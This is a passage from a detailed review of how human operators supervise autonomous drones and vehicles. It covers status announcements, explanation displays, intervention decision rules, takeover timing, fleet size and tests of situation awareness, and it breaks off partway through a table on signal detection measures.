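If the program believes ψ, it starts task e, such as sending a message to the operator. The identifier I lets it check that it has not already started this task.

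Their example is a drone that collects an object. The library contains three flight plans for use when nothing is wrong, a plan to return to base if a sensor fails, and a plan to land and park if the engine fails. An engine failure would unfold like this:

1. A request to collect the object arrives, and its status changes from pending to active.
2. The program believes that the sensors and engine are working, so it picks one of the flight plans. The drone takes off and follows the first path.
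3. The drone detects an engine fault, and "engine malfunction" becomes one of the program's beliefs.
4. This belief meets the flight plan's failure condition. The program abandons the path and looks for another way to handle the request.
5. None of the flight plans applies any longer, so the program chooses the plan for an engine fault, and the drone lands and parks.
6. "Parked" becomes a belief. An attention rule starts a new task, which sends the drone's GPS position to a person who can fetch it.

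The message helps with recovery, but it comes too late for an operator who needed to know that the drone was about to land. A designer could add a rule that announces the landing site as soon as "engine malfunction" becomes a belief, while the operator still has time to warn people there.

The program also estimates progress by dividing the number of steps reached by the number of steps in the current plan, counting the request and the choice of plan as steps. If it has reached step three of four, the estimate is 75 per cent. If that step fails and the program switches to step two of a five-step plan, the estimate falls to 40 per cent. An operator might take such a fall as a sign that the plan has changed.

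But this sign is unreliable. By the same count, a drone flying the first path in the example has reached step five of seven (71 per cent). When it switches to the parking plan, it has reached step two of three (67 per cent), so the figure hardly changes even though the drone has given up on collecting the object. Once it has parked, the original request would apparently count as successful, because the program has completed the plan it chose. The display therefore needs to show the name of the current plan as well as its progress, and to show "Collection abandoned, landed safely" instead of "Success".

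Archibald and colleagues verified the example with model checking, which examines every state a program can reach. They confirmed, among other things, that a belief that the drone has parked always leads to the task of sending its position. This is stronger evidence than a series of successful test flights, but it covers only what the program does once it has the belief.

### Explaining decisions in flight

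The drones that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied get much of their information from cameras. Onboard software detects people and weather, and the drone changes its behaviour in response. For example, it flies lower and slower in mist to keep the ground visible. The display then shows what the drone detected, what it is doing and why.

After the students' comments, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang redesigned the display so that a detailed explanation, with pictures from the camera, appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was lower. They then tested the display with 78 online workers who had no experience operating drones, each of whom watched one of five 90-second videos of simulated missions, and with seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. They paused each video after an explanation appeared and asked viewers what was happening.

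In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Most of the online workers (87.5 per cent) understood what the drone was doing, but on average they answered only 23 per cent of the questions about the situation correctly. For another video, in which a drone correctly reported mist, the average was 62.5 per cent. Five of the seven experienced people also believed there was a person on the ground.

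In the video with the false person, 81 per cent of the online workers checked the camera picture or mentioned wanting to, but many comments were about how hard it was to recognise objects in it. Advice to check the picture is therefore of limited use unless the picture is clear enough to show the mistake.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment shows that even experienced people can accept a wrong explanation when they have the means to check it. They conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their data do not establish this because they had no comparison group that watched the drones without explanations. The lower scores may also reflect a harder video.

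Shorter explanations seemed to help when two drones acted at once. With a brief explanation, 64 per cent of the online workers understood both events, compared with 48 per cent with a detailed one. But only about 16 people watched each video, so the difference amounts to two or three people.

The rule for hiding details would give the operator the least evidence when a drone is confident but wrong, which is when the operator needs it most. In one video, a drone mistakenly detected mist with high confidence, so the display gave only a brief explanation. Two of the seven experienced people noticed the mistake. The amount of evidence should depend on the harm a mistake could do as well as on the drone's confidence. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang ultimately recommend something close to this.

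The display worked better when a drone detected that it needed help. After its return-to-launch command failed, an icon blinked beside the words "Needs Manual Control". Six of the seven experienced people noticed the failure and said they would have taken control.

### Reporting a change in mission risk

A system should sometimes alert its operator while it is still on its route, because the plan may soon become impossible. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested a NASA assistant that reports such problems. Ten drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire, in two missions with the assistant and two without. In one mission of each pair, a drone's battery began to drain too quickly. In the other, a change in the weather reduced visibility for all four drones.

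The assistant gave the mission a risk score from 0 to 100, plotted the score over the last four minutes, and sent a chat message whenever it changed. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons. At a score of 50, the assistant also recommended a response, such as sending a drone back to base, and selected it in the menu so that the pilot only had to approve it.

All ten pilots acted on both problems when they had the assistant. Without it, only two acted on the battery problem and five on the weather. Dulchinos and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and report no significant difference in objective performance, but the difference on the battery problem is hard to attribute to chance. Eight pilots acted on it only when they had the assistant, and none did the reverse. If the assistant made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred experiments (p =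 0.008 in an exact test on these counts).

Pilots who acted on the weather also did so sooner with the assistant, after an average of 34 seconds compared with 67 without it. The real gap is larger, because the 67-second average leaves out the five pilots who never acted.

Yet the pilots rated their own situation awareness almost the same with the assistant (27.3 out of 46) as without it (27.4), perhaps because people can't easily rate their awareness of a problem they have missed.

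Half of the pilots approved a recommendation without previewing what it would do. Because the assistant's messages were scripted and its recommendations suited the problem, the experiment does not show how the pilots would have coped with a bad recommendation. A bare risk score is a poor announcement, because a pilot can't tell from "65 and rising" what is wrong or what will happen next. Several pilots wanted the reasons for a recommendation without having to ask.

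### Motion as a signal

People also infer what a machine will do next from how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities of motion that can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

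Suppose a drone could be heading for either of two neighbouring gardens. The most efficient path to the right-hand garden may begin almost straight ahead, which is predictable but doesn't show which garden the drone is heading for. A legible path would swing right early, making the flight slightly longer.

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, give a formula for the observer's inference. After a robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability that the observer assigns to goal G is proportional to

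P(G) × exp(V(S, G) − C − V(Q, G)).

P(G) is the probability of goal G before the robot moved, C is the cost of the movement so far, and V(x, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from x to G. Since C is the same for every goal, the movement favours the goal whose remaining cost has fallen most. If two equally likely gardens each cost 6 units to reach at the start, and now the right-hand one costs 4 and the left-hand one 5, the odds in favour of the right are e to 1, a probability of about 73 per cent. A legible planner chooses the path that maximises the probability of the true goal, giving most weight to the beginning, when the observer is least sure.

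Dragan and colleagues tested this with 18 people who prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people took a third less time to identify the right one with legible motion than with predictable motion. The whole task was not significantly faster, partly because some people looked back to check their guess. When the cups were further apart, legible motion had no advantage.

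The robot also followed paths that avoided collisions but were planned without considering the observer. People found these the hardest to read and sometimes saw intentions that were not there. One person said the robot had "tricked me". An operator may likewise mistake an erratic turn for a deliberate detour.

For an operator who knows the plan, this suggests that a drone should move predictably while it follows the route, and that if it has to turn off the route, it should turn early and clearly. But the people in the experiment stood beside the robot. A remote operator watching a small icon on a map may not notice a slightly wider turn, and an automated monitor may treat the turn as a deviation unless it has the new path. Legible motion is more useful to people near the vehicle, such as a ship's deck crew waiting for a helicopter drone to land.

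### Departures that the system does not recognise

A system can announce only the departures it recognises. In Archibald and colleagues' example, the attention rule depends on the program's belief that the drone has parked. If the engine fails but no sensor registers it, "engine malfunction" never becomes a belief, so the program keeps the flight plan active and may go on reporting progress as the drone descends. The rules work as designed, and the model checker would still find that they hold.

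A drone whose GPS is being spoofed can also report that it is on its route when it is not, because its position estimate is wrong. The drone that mistook an object for a person did announce that it was leaving its search pattern, but it gave the wrong reason because it had not detected its mistake. Better wording or a more noticeable alert would not solve either problem.

Operators who rely on announcements may also take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The supervisors in Bogg and Birrell's experiment mostly did not intervene when a vehicle had not requested help, but a vehicle that fails to detect that it is stuck won't send a request.

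Operators therefore still need a separate monitor that uses different evidence from the system's own. Suppose that out of 1,000 departures from the plan, the drone fails to announce 100 and the monitor fails to detect 200. If the failures are unrelated, the two will miss about 20 of the same departures. But if all 100 unannounced departures come from GPS errors and the monitor relies on the same GPS reading, both may miss all 100. A monitor that used radar, a position fixed from the ground or a comparison between the camera picture and the map would be more useful.

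The ground station also needs a way to check that a silent drone is still following the plan. If the drone reports its position and plan version every few seconds, the ground station can alert the operator when a report is missing. This would reveal a broken link or a crashed program, but not an error in the drone's estimate of its position, so the ground station should also compare each report with a position from another source. If they disagree, the message should give both positions, for example "Drone reports on route. Radar shows it 300 metres east", because the operator may have to decide which one to believe.

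## Deciding whether to intervene and taking control in time

An operator who knows that a drone has left its plan still has to decide whether to stop it. The drone may have left the plan for a good reason that the operator can't see or hasn't had time to read.

### Judging a surprise on its merits

In a September 2026 War on the Rocks article on correct but unexpected behaviour, a test pilot argues that operators of autonomous combat aircraft should expect surprises and judge them on their merits. Under existing procedures, operators treat a surprise as a malfunction. This makes sense for software that follows fixed rules, since it should do only what its programmers wrote. But the new aircraft are flown by agents that work out their own way to meet a goal, and engineers build them to find solutions an operator may not anticipate.

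Suppose one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable. The operator may expect the aircraft to fly along the new boundary, but the agent may cut the corner to cover more ground. Nothing is wrong, and an operator who overrides the turn loses the extra coverage. The pilot warns that in the stress of combat, operators without guidance will reject whatever they don't understand.

The pilot wants a manual that would apply to all such aircraft and rate each task by how hard it is for the agent. An agent trained to support ground troops within a rectangular area may adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of another shape. A human pilot would probably find the strike mission harder than the change of shape. The manual's risk ratings would also be given as probabilities and reflect how much attention the operator can spare.

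The same pilot's experience is part of the case for stopping first. On the software's first live flight in one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold a height and speed and decide which way to turn to stay inside an area. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot ordered it onto a pre-planned heading because another unexpected turn might have led to a mid-air collision. The order worked without anyone having to explain the turn first.

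People also need evidence and time to judge a system's unexpected behavior, and they can misjudge it even when they have both. Most of the experienced viewers did so when Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's drone mistook an object for a person.

Whether operators should intervene by default when a system surprises them depends on the consequences of a mistake. An agent that distracts an enemy may be saving a fighter pilot's life, so stopping it needlessly could be disastrous. Stopping a parcel drone over a town usually just delays a parcel. Operators therefore have much more reason to tolerate surprises in combat than in deliveries, where an unusual route has little benefit.

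### A procedure for deciding

A simple calculation makes the comparison explicit. Let p be the probability that the departure is a fault, L the harm from leaving a faulty system alone, and S the harm from stopping a system that was right. If stopping prevents the harm from a fault, it is the better choice when

pL > (1 − p)S, or p > S / (S + L).

Suppose a parcel drone turns off its route over a town for no stated reason. If a crash would be 50 times as bad as a late parcel, L is 50 and S is 1. The operator should then stop the drone if the chance of a fault is more than 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. If 12 of the company's last 200 unexplained turns were faults, the chance is about 6 per cent, so the operator should stop the drone even though the turn is probably harmless.

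Now suppose the drone climbs suddenly near a helicopter. Stopping the climb could cause a collision, so S may also be 50. The threshold is then 50 per cent, and the operator should let the drone climb unless a fault is the more likely explanation.

Nobody can do this arithmetic in a few seconds, so planners should work out the answers before the flight and turn them into a short procedure:

1. Check whether the plan authorises the departure and whether its trigger is present. If the drone may climb to avoid people and the camera shows someone below, let it climb and keep watching.
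2. Otherwise, compare the time left with the time a diagnosis would take. If there is enough time, look for the reason before acting.
3. If there isn't, take an action that can be undone and would do little harm if the drone was right, such as holding position. Then diagnose.
4. If every available action could do serious harm or can't be undone, intervene only if the chance of a fault is above the threshold.

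The test pilot's pre-planned heading fits the third step, because the aircraft could turn back later. The Watchkeeper pilot could not undo his decision to cut the engine at 40 feet. If he had known that the aircraft was already abandoning its landing, following the fourth step would have meant leaving it alone. But he believed it was on the grass, where cutting the engine would have seemed much safer. The procedure can't correct an operator's mistaken belief about the situation, although it does call for more certainty before an irreversible action.

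Whether an action is safe also depends on where the aircraft is along its route. A drone that can hover may do so safely over a field but not in the path of a helicopter, and a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle instead. The briefing should therefore name a safe action for each leg.

### Waiting for a system that will not act

Operators can also fail to intervene because they expect the system to deal with the problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) examined this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car that seemed to drive itself almost perfectly, with a safety driver in the back seat. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed either a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object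 while looking at it.

The researchers had told the drivers to supervise the car and intervene when necessary, for example if there was an object in the lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but neither the instructions nor the reminders prevented the crashes.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used the videos to time each driver's reactions. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, disappeared behind the car in front, and reappeared with about 3 seconds left. After the test, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Typical high-trust and low-trust drivers both showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but low-trust drivers began to steer with 1.9 seconds left and high-trust drivers with only 1.1 seconds left.

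All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Of those who crashed, about half never began to steer, and 95 per cent said they had expected the car to act. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made little difference, as 9 of 30 crashed with that rule and 12 of 46 without it.

The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the reaction times because drivers gave them afterwards, and someone who has just hit an object without steering has an obvious reason to say they trusted the car. The drivers also knew they were in a study, on a track with only one other vehicle. Still, many of them plainly saw the object and did nothing in time, so making the hazard more visible would not have been enough to get them to intervene.

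These drivers misunderstood the car's contingency plan and expected it to avoid an obstacle it could not detect. Drone operators also need to know such limits, and they may need a reminder when one applies. A message such as "This drone does not detect cranes. Crane ahead on this leg" is more useful than a general warning in training, which operators may easily forget after 30 minutes of faultless flight.

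In Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza's *It's about time!* (2022), 48 drivers met the same hazard, with a balloon car as the object. Thirty-three of them could read or use a phone while the car drove itself, and it issued a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before they would reach the object. The other 15 steered while adaptive cruise control managed their speed. None of the 48 crashed. Drivers who got the earlier request braked earlier, some before the object reappeared.

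This suggests that drivers respond well when they know they are responsible for acting. However, the drivers all worked for Volvo Cars, so they may have been unusually familiar with such systems. The request also came before the object was a visible threat. Such an early request is possible only if something has detected the problem or the system is approaching a known limit, so a driver would not get one for a garbage bag that the car hadn't detected.

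### Taking over when nothing is wrong

A needless takeover can also cause an accident. Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, cite a simulator study in which drivers interrupted between 15.7 and 25.5 per cent of a car's correct emergency braking manoeuvres, sometimes causing a collision. In another study they cite, more than half of the drivers interrupted manoeuvres meant to bring the car to a safe state.

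Their own test-track experiment was more reassuring. A hidden experimenter made the car brake for a cardboard box or swerve round it. Only 2 of 34 drivers intervened, both safely, although about a third reached for the steering wheel. By then, the drivers had spent about two hours with the system, the manoeuvres were moderate, and the drivers could see the reason for them. A drone operator who sees a sudden turn on a map may not be able to see the reason for it.

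Conflicting evidence can also prompt a takeover. Andersson and Othman (2026), in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, showed 33 people videos of a supply vehicle with a drone scouting ahead of it. When the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's sensors, participants were more likely to take manual control but did not take significantly longer to decide. They may have had too little information for more thought to help. The drone passed each place before the vehicle did, so its picture could be out of date when the vehicle arrived. Andersson and Othman suggest showing the time difference between the two views. An operator could then see that a fallen log in one picture and a clear road in the other might both be correct.

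Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found in *How Can I Trust You?* that drivers in a simulator took over more often when the risk was high. This need not be an error, because a larger L lowers the threshold for stopping. The drivers' trust fell after the automation failed but later recovered fully, so one bad experience may not make an operator cautious for long.

Experience flying crewed aircraft seems to affect how trustworthy operators consider drone systems. In the 2026 survey by Grindley and colleagues, 38 drone operators rated their general tendency to trust automation and the trustworthiness of drone systems. Those with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft rated drone systems significantly less trustworthy than the others did, but their general tendency to trust automation was no different.

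The survey did not measure takeovers. Experienced pilots might intervene sooner when something is wrong, as the low-trust drivers did, or more often when nothing is wrong. They might also be right about the equipment. Training should therefore teach both groups which tasks the system does reliably and which it doesn't, rather than raise or lower their trust in general.

### Choosing how much control to take

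Operators can intervene without flying by hand. They can usually choose among several kinds of control, and the more direct ones leave less of the work to the automation.

| Intervention | Example | What the operator takes on |
|---|---|---|
| New goal | "Return the parcel to the depot" | Checking the route that the drone chooses |
| New route | "Go to waypoint 8 by way of waypoint 6" | Keeping the route clear of hazards |
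| Preset safe action | "Hold" | Deciding what to do next before the battery runs low |
| Direct command to the autopilot | "Heading 090, height 80 metres" | Watching for obstacles and ending the command |
| Manual flight | Moving the controls | All of this, and keeping the drone steady |

The operator should choose the least direct kind of intervention that avoids the faulty part of the system. If the plan is bad, a new route is enough. If the autopilot is faulty, it may fly the new route wrongly too, and the operator may need manual control. If the position reading is false, "return to the depot" could send the drone to the wrong place.

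The Global Hawk that crashed near Grand Forks needed a new route, but its crew changed its altitude instead. The aircraft accepted the command and still overshot the base. A display could help by showing the effect of each command, for example "Height changes to 80 metres. Route stays the same."

Manual flight is also harder when the operator is far away, because signals are delayed. Suppose a picture takes 0.6 seconds to reach the ground and a command takes 0.6 seconds to reach the drone. The operator sees the effect of a control movement 1.2 seconds after making it, and a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 36 metres in that time. An operator who sees no response may push the control further and then have to correct too large a turn. The delay matters less when the operator sends a new heading instead, because the onboard autopilot makes the small corrections.

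Delay matters even when the operator has only one command to send. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remotely operated road vehicles, lists slow and unreliable links among the reasons a remote operator may be less able to intervene in time than someone in the vehicle. The display should show "Command sent", "Command received" and "Drone turning" as separate statuses, so the operator can tell a slow link from a drone that isn't responding.

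### Recovering the picture

After taking control, the operator may still not know why the system left its plan or what state it is in. Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues found in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* that all drivers switched the automation off within 10 seconds of a request, but the order and timing of their actions varied. Switching it off is only part of taking over, since a driver can have both hands on the wheel before working out which lane is free.

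*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* reports that drivers busy with a second task responded more slowly than those without one, and their response times varied more. It also reports that drivers under no time pressure took longer than earlier studies had suggested. Designers who plan around the average driver in a hurry will therefore leave many people too little time to take over.

There is less evidence about drones. Grindley, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation*, reviewed 188 publications and included 52, from fields such as crewed flight, healthcare, shipping and robotics. The remedies fell into four groups: better interfaces, training, changes to the automation, and changes to the organisation. They concluded that the literature was small and that researchers needed to better understand how these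 remedies would work for drones.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a US Army experiment that gives some evidence on who should decide when to hand over work to automation. In it, 24 Army aviators did several tasks at once on a computer, while software estimated their workload and could automate some of the work. In some sessions the aviators decided when to hand it over, and in others the software forced the handover. The display either explained the automation's state and reasons or left them out.

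When aviators chose the handover themselves, they understood the situation better afterwards, relied on the automation more appropriately and watched it less than when the software forced the handover. Explanations increased their workload, and their comprehension and prediction were better without explanations. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handovers, with explanations available on request or only in certain phases.

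In these handovers, the person gave work to the automation, whereas an operator who intervenes takes work back. The aviators were also doing laboratory tasks rather than flying. The result supports letting an operator prepare before accepting control when there is time, but it doesn't show how people cope with a sudden failure. The finding against explanations doesn't rule out showing operators the plan, since a display can show the next turn without explaining it.

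When the Peregrine helicopter drone fell towards the sea beside HMS Lancaster, Hill had no chance to prepare. According to the Royal Navy, two engineers watching the landing were as surprised as he was. He estimated that the aircraft would have touched the water a quarter of a second later. With so little time, even a short delay in the link could have led to the loss of the aircraft.

The operator made the drone safe before working out what was happening. By his own account, he climbed to a safe height, took a moment to think, and then landed the drone by hand. Other operators could follow the same order, because a drone at a safe height gives them time to check its mode, its plan and the position of its controls. In the Nogales crash, the pilot switched consoles without checking the lever that now controlled the fuel, and the engine stopped.

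Hill was the first drone pilot to receive the "Green Endorsement", a high award for air safety. He said that nobody could train for such an emergency and called his response "just reaction". Operators can't rehearse every computer error, but they can practise the three buttons and the climb until they no longer have to think about them. Designers could also replace the three buttons with one, if they can prevent accidental presses.

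### Spending the time budget

In the earlier example, a delivery drone drifts sideways and its monitor leaves the operator 17.3 seconds before it reaches the edge of its corridor. Suppose the link delay takes 1.2 seconds in all, counting both the alert and the command. The operator needs 4 seconds to notice the alert, 7 to diagnose the problem and 2 to enter a command. This leaves

17.3 − 1.2 − 4 − 7 − 2 = 3.1 seconds.

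After the operator's command arrives, the drone still has to turn. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* criticises the usual measure of takeover time for leaving out the manoeuvre that makes the vehicle safe, and proposes measures that include it. In this example, the drone is 16 metres from the edge of the corridor when the command arrives. If it takes a second to start turning and then turns at 7 degrees per second, it drifts another 9 metres towards the edge before it flies parallel to the route. The remaining 7 metres are less than half of a typical 15-metre position error. If such an error delays the alert, the drone will leave the corridor even though the operator acted on time.

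Ordering a stop before diagnosing the fault saves the 7 seconds that diagnosis takes. Suppose the drone needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to brake to a hover, and drifts 26 metres sideways as it brakes. If the operator orders a stop as soon as they notice the alert, the drone stops 26 metres inside the corridor. If they diagnose the fault first, it stops 10 metres outside. By the time they finish the diagnosis, only a turn can keep the drone inside, and a drone with a steering fault may be unable to turn.

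These figures also assume that the operator is free when the alert arrives. Suppose other work takes up 30 per cent of the operator's time, in tasks of 20 seconds that he or she always finishes first. An alert that arrives during a task is equally likely to come at any point in it. Before counting the turn, the operator can afford to lose only 3.1 seconds, so the share of responses that come too late is

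0.3 × (20 − 3.1) / 20 = 0.25, or about 25 per cent.

Warning the operator 10 seconds earlier raises the spare time to 13.1 seconds and cuts the share to about 10 per cent. If the operator also has to allow for the turn, the figures are 28 and 13 per cent.

To give this warning, the monitor would have to detect that the drone is travelling in the wrong direction. A lower position threshold can't provide it, because ten seconds before the original alert the drone is only 8 metres off its route, well within the normal position error.

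People may also take longer to respond when they have more warning. *It's about time!* cites a review of driving studies by McDonald and colleagues in which each additional second of warning added 0.27 seconds to the takeover time. If the same applied here, the earlier warning would reduce late responses from 25 per cent to about 14 per cent, rather than to 10 per cent. But most of those studies gave the warning when the situation was already critical. On the test track, drivers took about as long to get ready with 18 seconds of warning as with 9, so the earlier warning could still reduce late responses to 10 per cent.

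### How many systems one person can supervise

The other work that makes an operator late is often another drone. Researchers estimate how many robots one person can run with a formula called fan-out:

F = N / I + 1.

N is the neglect time, or how long a robot can work before it needs attention again, and I is the interaction time, or how long the operator then spends on it. If a delivery drone needs 20 seconds of attention and then flies for 180 seconds without any, F is 10. While the operator deals with one drone, the other nine can fly unattended.

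The formula assumes that drones need help one at a time. If two need help at once, one has to wait, so a more cautious version adds the average waiting time, W, to the interaction time, I: F = N / (I + W) + 1. With an average wait of 10 seconds, the same operator can run seven drones.

Even the cautious version measures how many drones the operator can keep working, which may be far more than he or she can rescue. With these invented figures, each drone takes up 10 per cent of the operator's time. The table applies the previous example's calculation to fleets of different sizes and does not yet include the turn.

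| Drones | Time spent on the others | Responses too late | Too late with a warning 10 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| 4 | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 90% | 76% | 31% |

An operator with ten drones could do all the routine work and still respond too late to three-quarters of the emergencies. Letting urgent alerts interrupt other tasks would help more than slightly reducing the number of drones, as long as the operator can safely leave those tasks unfinished.

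In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, Bogg and Birrell (2025) tested how the number of vehicles affects operators. Their 24 participants, who also provided the withheld-alert result, had the best situation awareness with five road vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. They coped with nine for a short time without a significant loss of performance, although Machinery Market, a trade publication, reports a considerable drop at nine. With three vehicles, participants tended to micromanage and called for help when they didn't need it. Operators of small fleets may therefore intervene more often than they need to, even though they have more time for necessary interventions.

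Coventry University presents five vehicles as a workable number, but this applies only to monitoring, because participants handed stuck vehicles to someone else. According to Machinery Market, they took an average of 13 seconds to respond. A stationary car can often wait that long, but in the drone example the same delay would leave the second operator about 4 seconds to understand the problem and take control. About every ten minutes, each vehicle also presented a situation meant to prompt a call. In a service where vehicles seldom need help, operators would have less to keep them alert.

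Some companies plan for one person to supervise more than 30 road vehicles, according to *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* This could work if the vehicles can nearly always stop safely and wait for help, but it would be much harder to justify for aircraft that need a response within seconds.

Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a more demanding test, in which certified pilots each supervised four large simulated drones that dropped water or retardant on a wildfire. The pilots also took orders by radio from an "air boss" and had to keep the drones away from other aircraft. They managed four drones successfully even in complex situations, but did worse when other aircraft entered the area, especially when two came in at once from distant places. The university does not say how many pilots took part or how much their performance fell. The fan-out formula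 would miss this pattern, because the routine work fitted into the available time until two urgent problems coincided.

There is not yet strong evidence for how many drones one operator can supervise. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report for the FAA by a group of universities, reviewed about 100 publications on supervising several drones. None was a field study of realistic missions, and very few measured safety outcomes such as lost drones or collisions. Most participants in the experiments had no drone pilot's certificate or other aviation experience.

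A company can set its own limit on how many drones one operator supervises by measuring how long operators take to notice a problem, diagnose it and send a command, then adding the link delay and the time the manoeuvre takes. It should assign more drones only while enough responses still arrive in time. The limit can vary during a flight. An operator might watch six drones in cruise, where each can hold safely, but hand over the other five when one begins to lower a parcel over a garden.

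## Testing whether operators know the plan and catch departures

Before a supervision arrangement goes into service, a safety manager, customer or regulator must decide whether to accept it. They need evidence both that operators know the plan and that they act when the system leaves it, because one does not guarantee the other. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) points out that an expert may perform adequately with poor awareness, and a novice may perform badly with good awareness.

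### Freezing the simulation to test knowledge

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the assessor stops a simulated flight at an unpredictable moment and blanks the displays. The operator answers questions from memory, and the assessor compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. Roth and Schulte's blank map was a test of this kind. To test plan awareness, the assessor also has to ask what the system will do next.

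Suppose the parcel drone is flying at 30 metres per second and will turn left through 90 degrees at waypoint 6 in 20 seconds. The assessor freezes the simulation and asks:

| Question | Correct answer | Needed for a full mark |
|---|---|---|
| Where will the drone be in 60 seconds? | 1,200 metres beyond waypoint 6 on the new leg | A mark on the map within 300 metres |
| What will it do at waypoint 6? | Turn left and descend to 60 metres | Both actions |
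| What will it do if the link fails now? | Hold for two minutes, then land at Riverside | The action and the landing site |
| What may it do without asking you? | Climb to avoid a person or an aircraft | Both triggers, and no invented ones |

An operator who has forgotten the turn will assume the drone keeps its current heading and predict a position about 1,700 metres from the right place. On a long straight leg, the same assumption would give the correct answer. Most freezes should therefore come shortly before a turn, a descent or some other change, with a few on straight legs so that operators don't learn to expect a change after every freeze.

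The link is still working at the freeze, so the assessor can't get the answer to the third question from the simulation and has to look it up in the contingency plan loaded on the drone. If operators consistently give a different answer, the briefing may have described an older version of the plan.

The assessor should score each question separately. An average of 75 per cent could mean that operators forget occasional details, or that none of them knows what happens when the link fails. Asking operators how sure they are also helps, because the fighter pilots in Sulistyawati's study were most overconfident about predictions.

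Nguyen and colleagues list several objections to freezing: it interrupts the task, is hard to do outside a simulator, and may measure memory instead of awareness. The last objection is important here because the display blanks when an operator might have glanced at it, so someone who can find the lost-link plan in a second scores no better than someone who doesn't know it exists.

The main alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the assessor asks questions while the flight continues and the displays stay on, and records how long each answer takes. SPAM also works during real operations, but a question can direct operators to information they would otherwise have missed. Assessors can sensibly freeze the simulation to test what the operator must know without looking, such as the rule for an automatic abort, and use timed questions for what the operator has time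 to look up.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) drew on 14 earlier reviews and counted 38 measurement tools. It found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, but noted concerns about usability. Self-ratings are easier to collect, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that good performance can inflate them.

Eye tracking doesn't interrupt the operator. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (Sekkati, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a review of 25 studies, eye movements were the physiological measure most reliably associated with answers to direct questions. But an eye tracker can show only that an operator looked at the next waypoint, and people sometimes look at things without taking them in.

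### Inserting departures to test behaviour

The assessor next makes the simulated drone leave its plan and watches what the operator does. A test that contains only faults would give a perfect score to someone who stops the drone at every surprise, so it also needs justified departures. The most informative ones come in pairs that look alike on the map:

- The drone climbs over a garden with a person below, and climbs over one with nobody below.
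- The drone turns round a closed helicopter zone, and makes the same turn when the zone is open.
- The drone turns for home because its battery is low, and turns for home with a full battery.

The test should also include a bad plan that the drone follows exactly, a frozen position reading, and a fault that the drone doesn't announce. Operators should not know how many events to expect or when they will happen.

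For each event, the assessor records when the first sign appeared, when the operator noticed it, when the operator sent a command, and whether the command made the drone safe. The assessor records noticing separately because some participants in the FAA's experiment saw the drift and then waited for the alarm. If operators normally report problems to a colleague by radio, the time of the call shows roughly when they noticed, without adding an artificial task. A correct command that comes too late to keep the drone in its corridor counts as a miss.

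The assessor also counts needless interventions and notes the consequences each would have had, because an average would hide the few that could cause a collision.

The choice of participants affects all these figures. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), guidance from an aircraft manufacturers' association, calls including representative end users a core best practice. For a drone delivery service, these are the people who will work its shifts, rather than the engineers who designed the drone and already know why it turns.

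### Separating sensitivity from readiness to act

Operators who catch more faults may be better at telling faults from justified departures, or they may just intervene more readily. Bogg and Birrell's participants intervened more often when the amber alert was missing, whether or not the vehicle needed help, so they seem to have become readier to act.

Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each event gives the operator some evidence that something is wrong. Faults give more evidence on average than justified departures, but the two ranges overlap. The operator intervenes when the evidence passes their own threshold. Intervening in a fault is a hit, and intervening in a justified departure is a false alarm.

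Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.282. Readiness to act depends on where the operator sets the threshold, which the measure c describes:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A value of zero is neutral, and a negative value means that the operator intervenes readily. Suppose an assessor compares two displays:

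| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90% | 96% |
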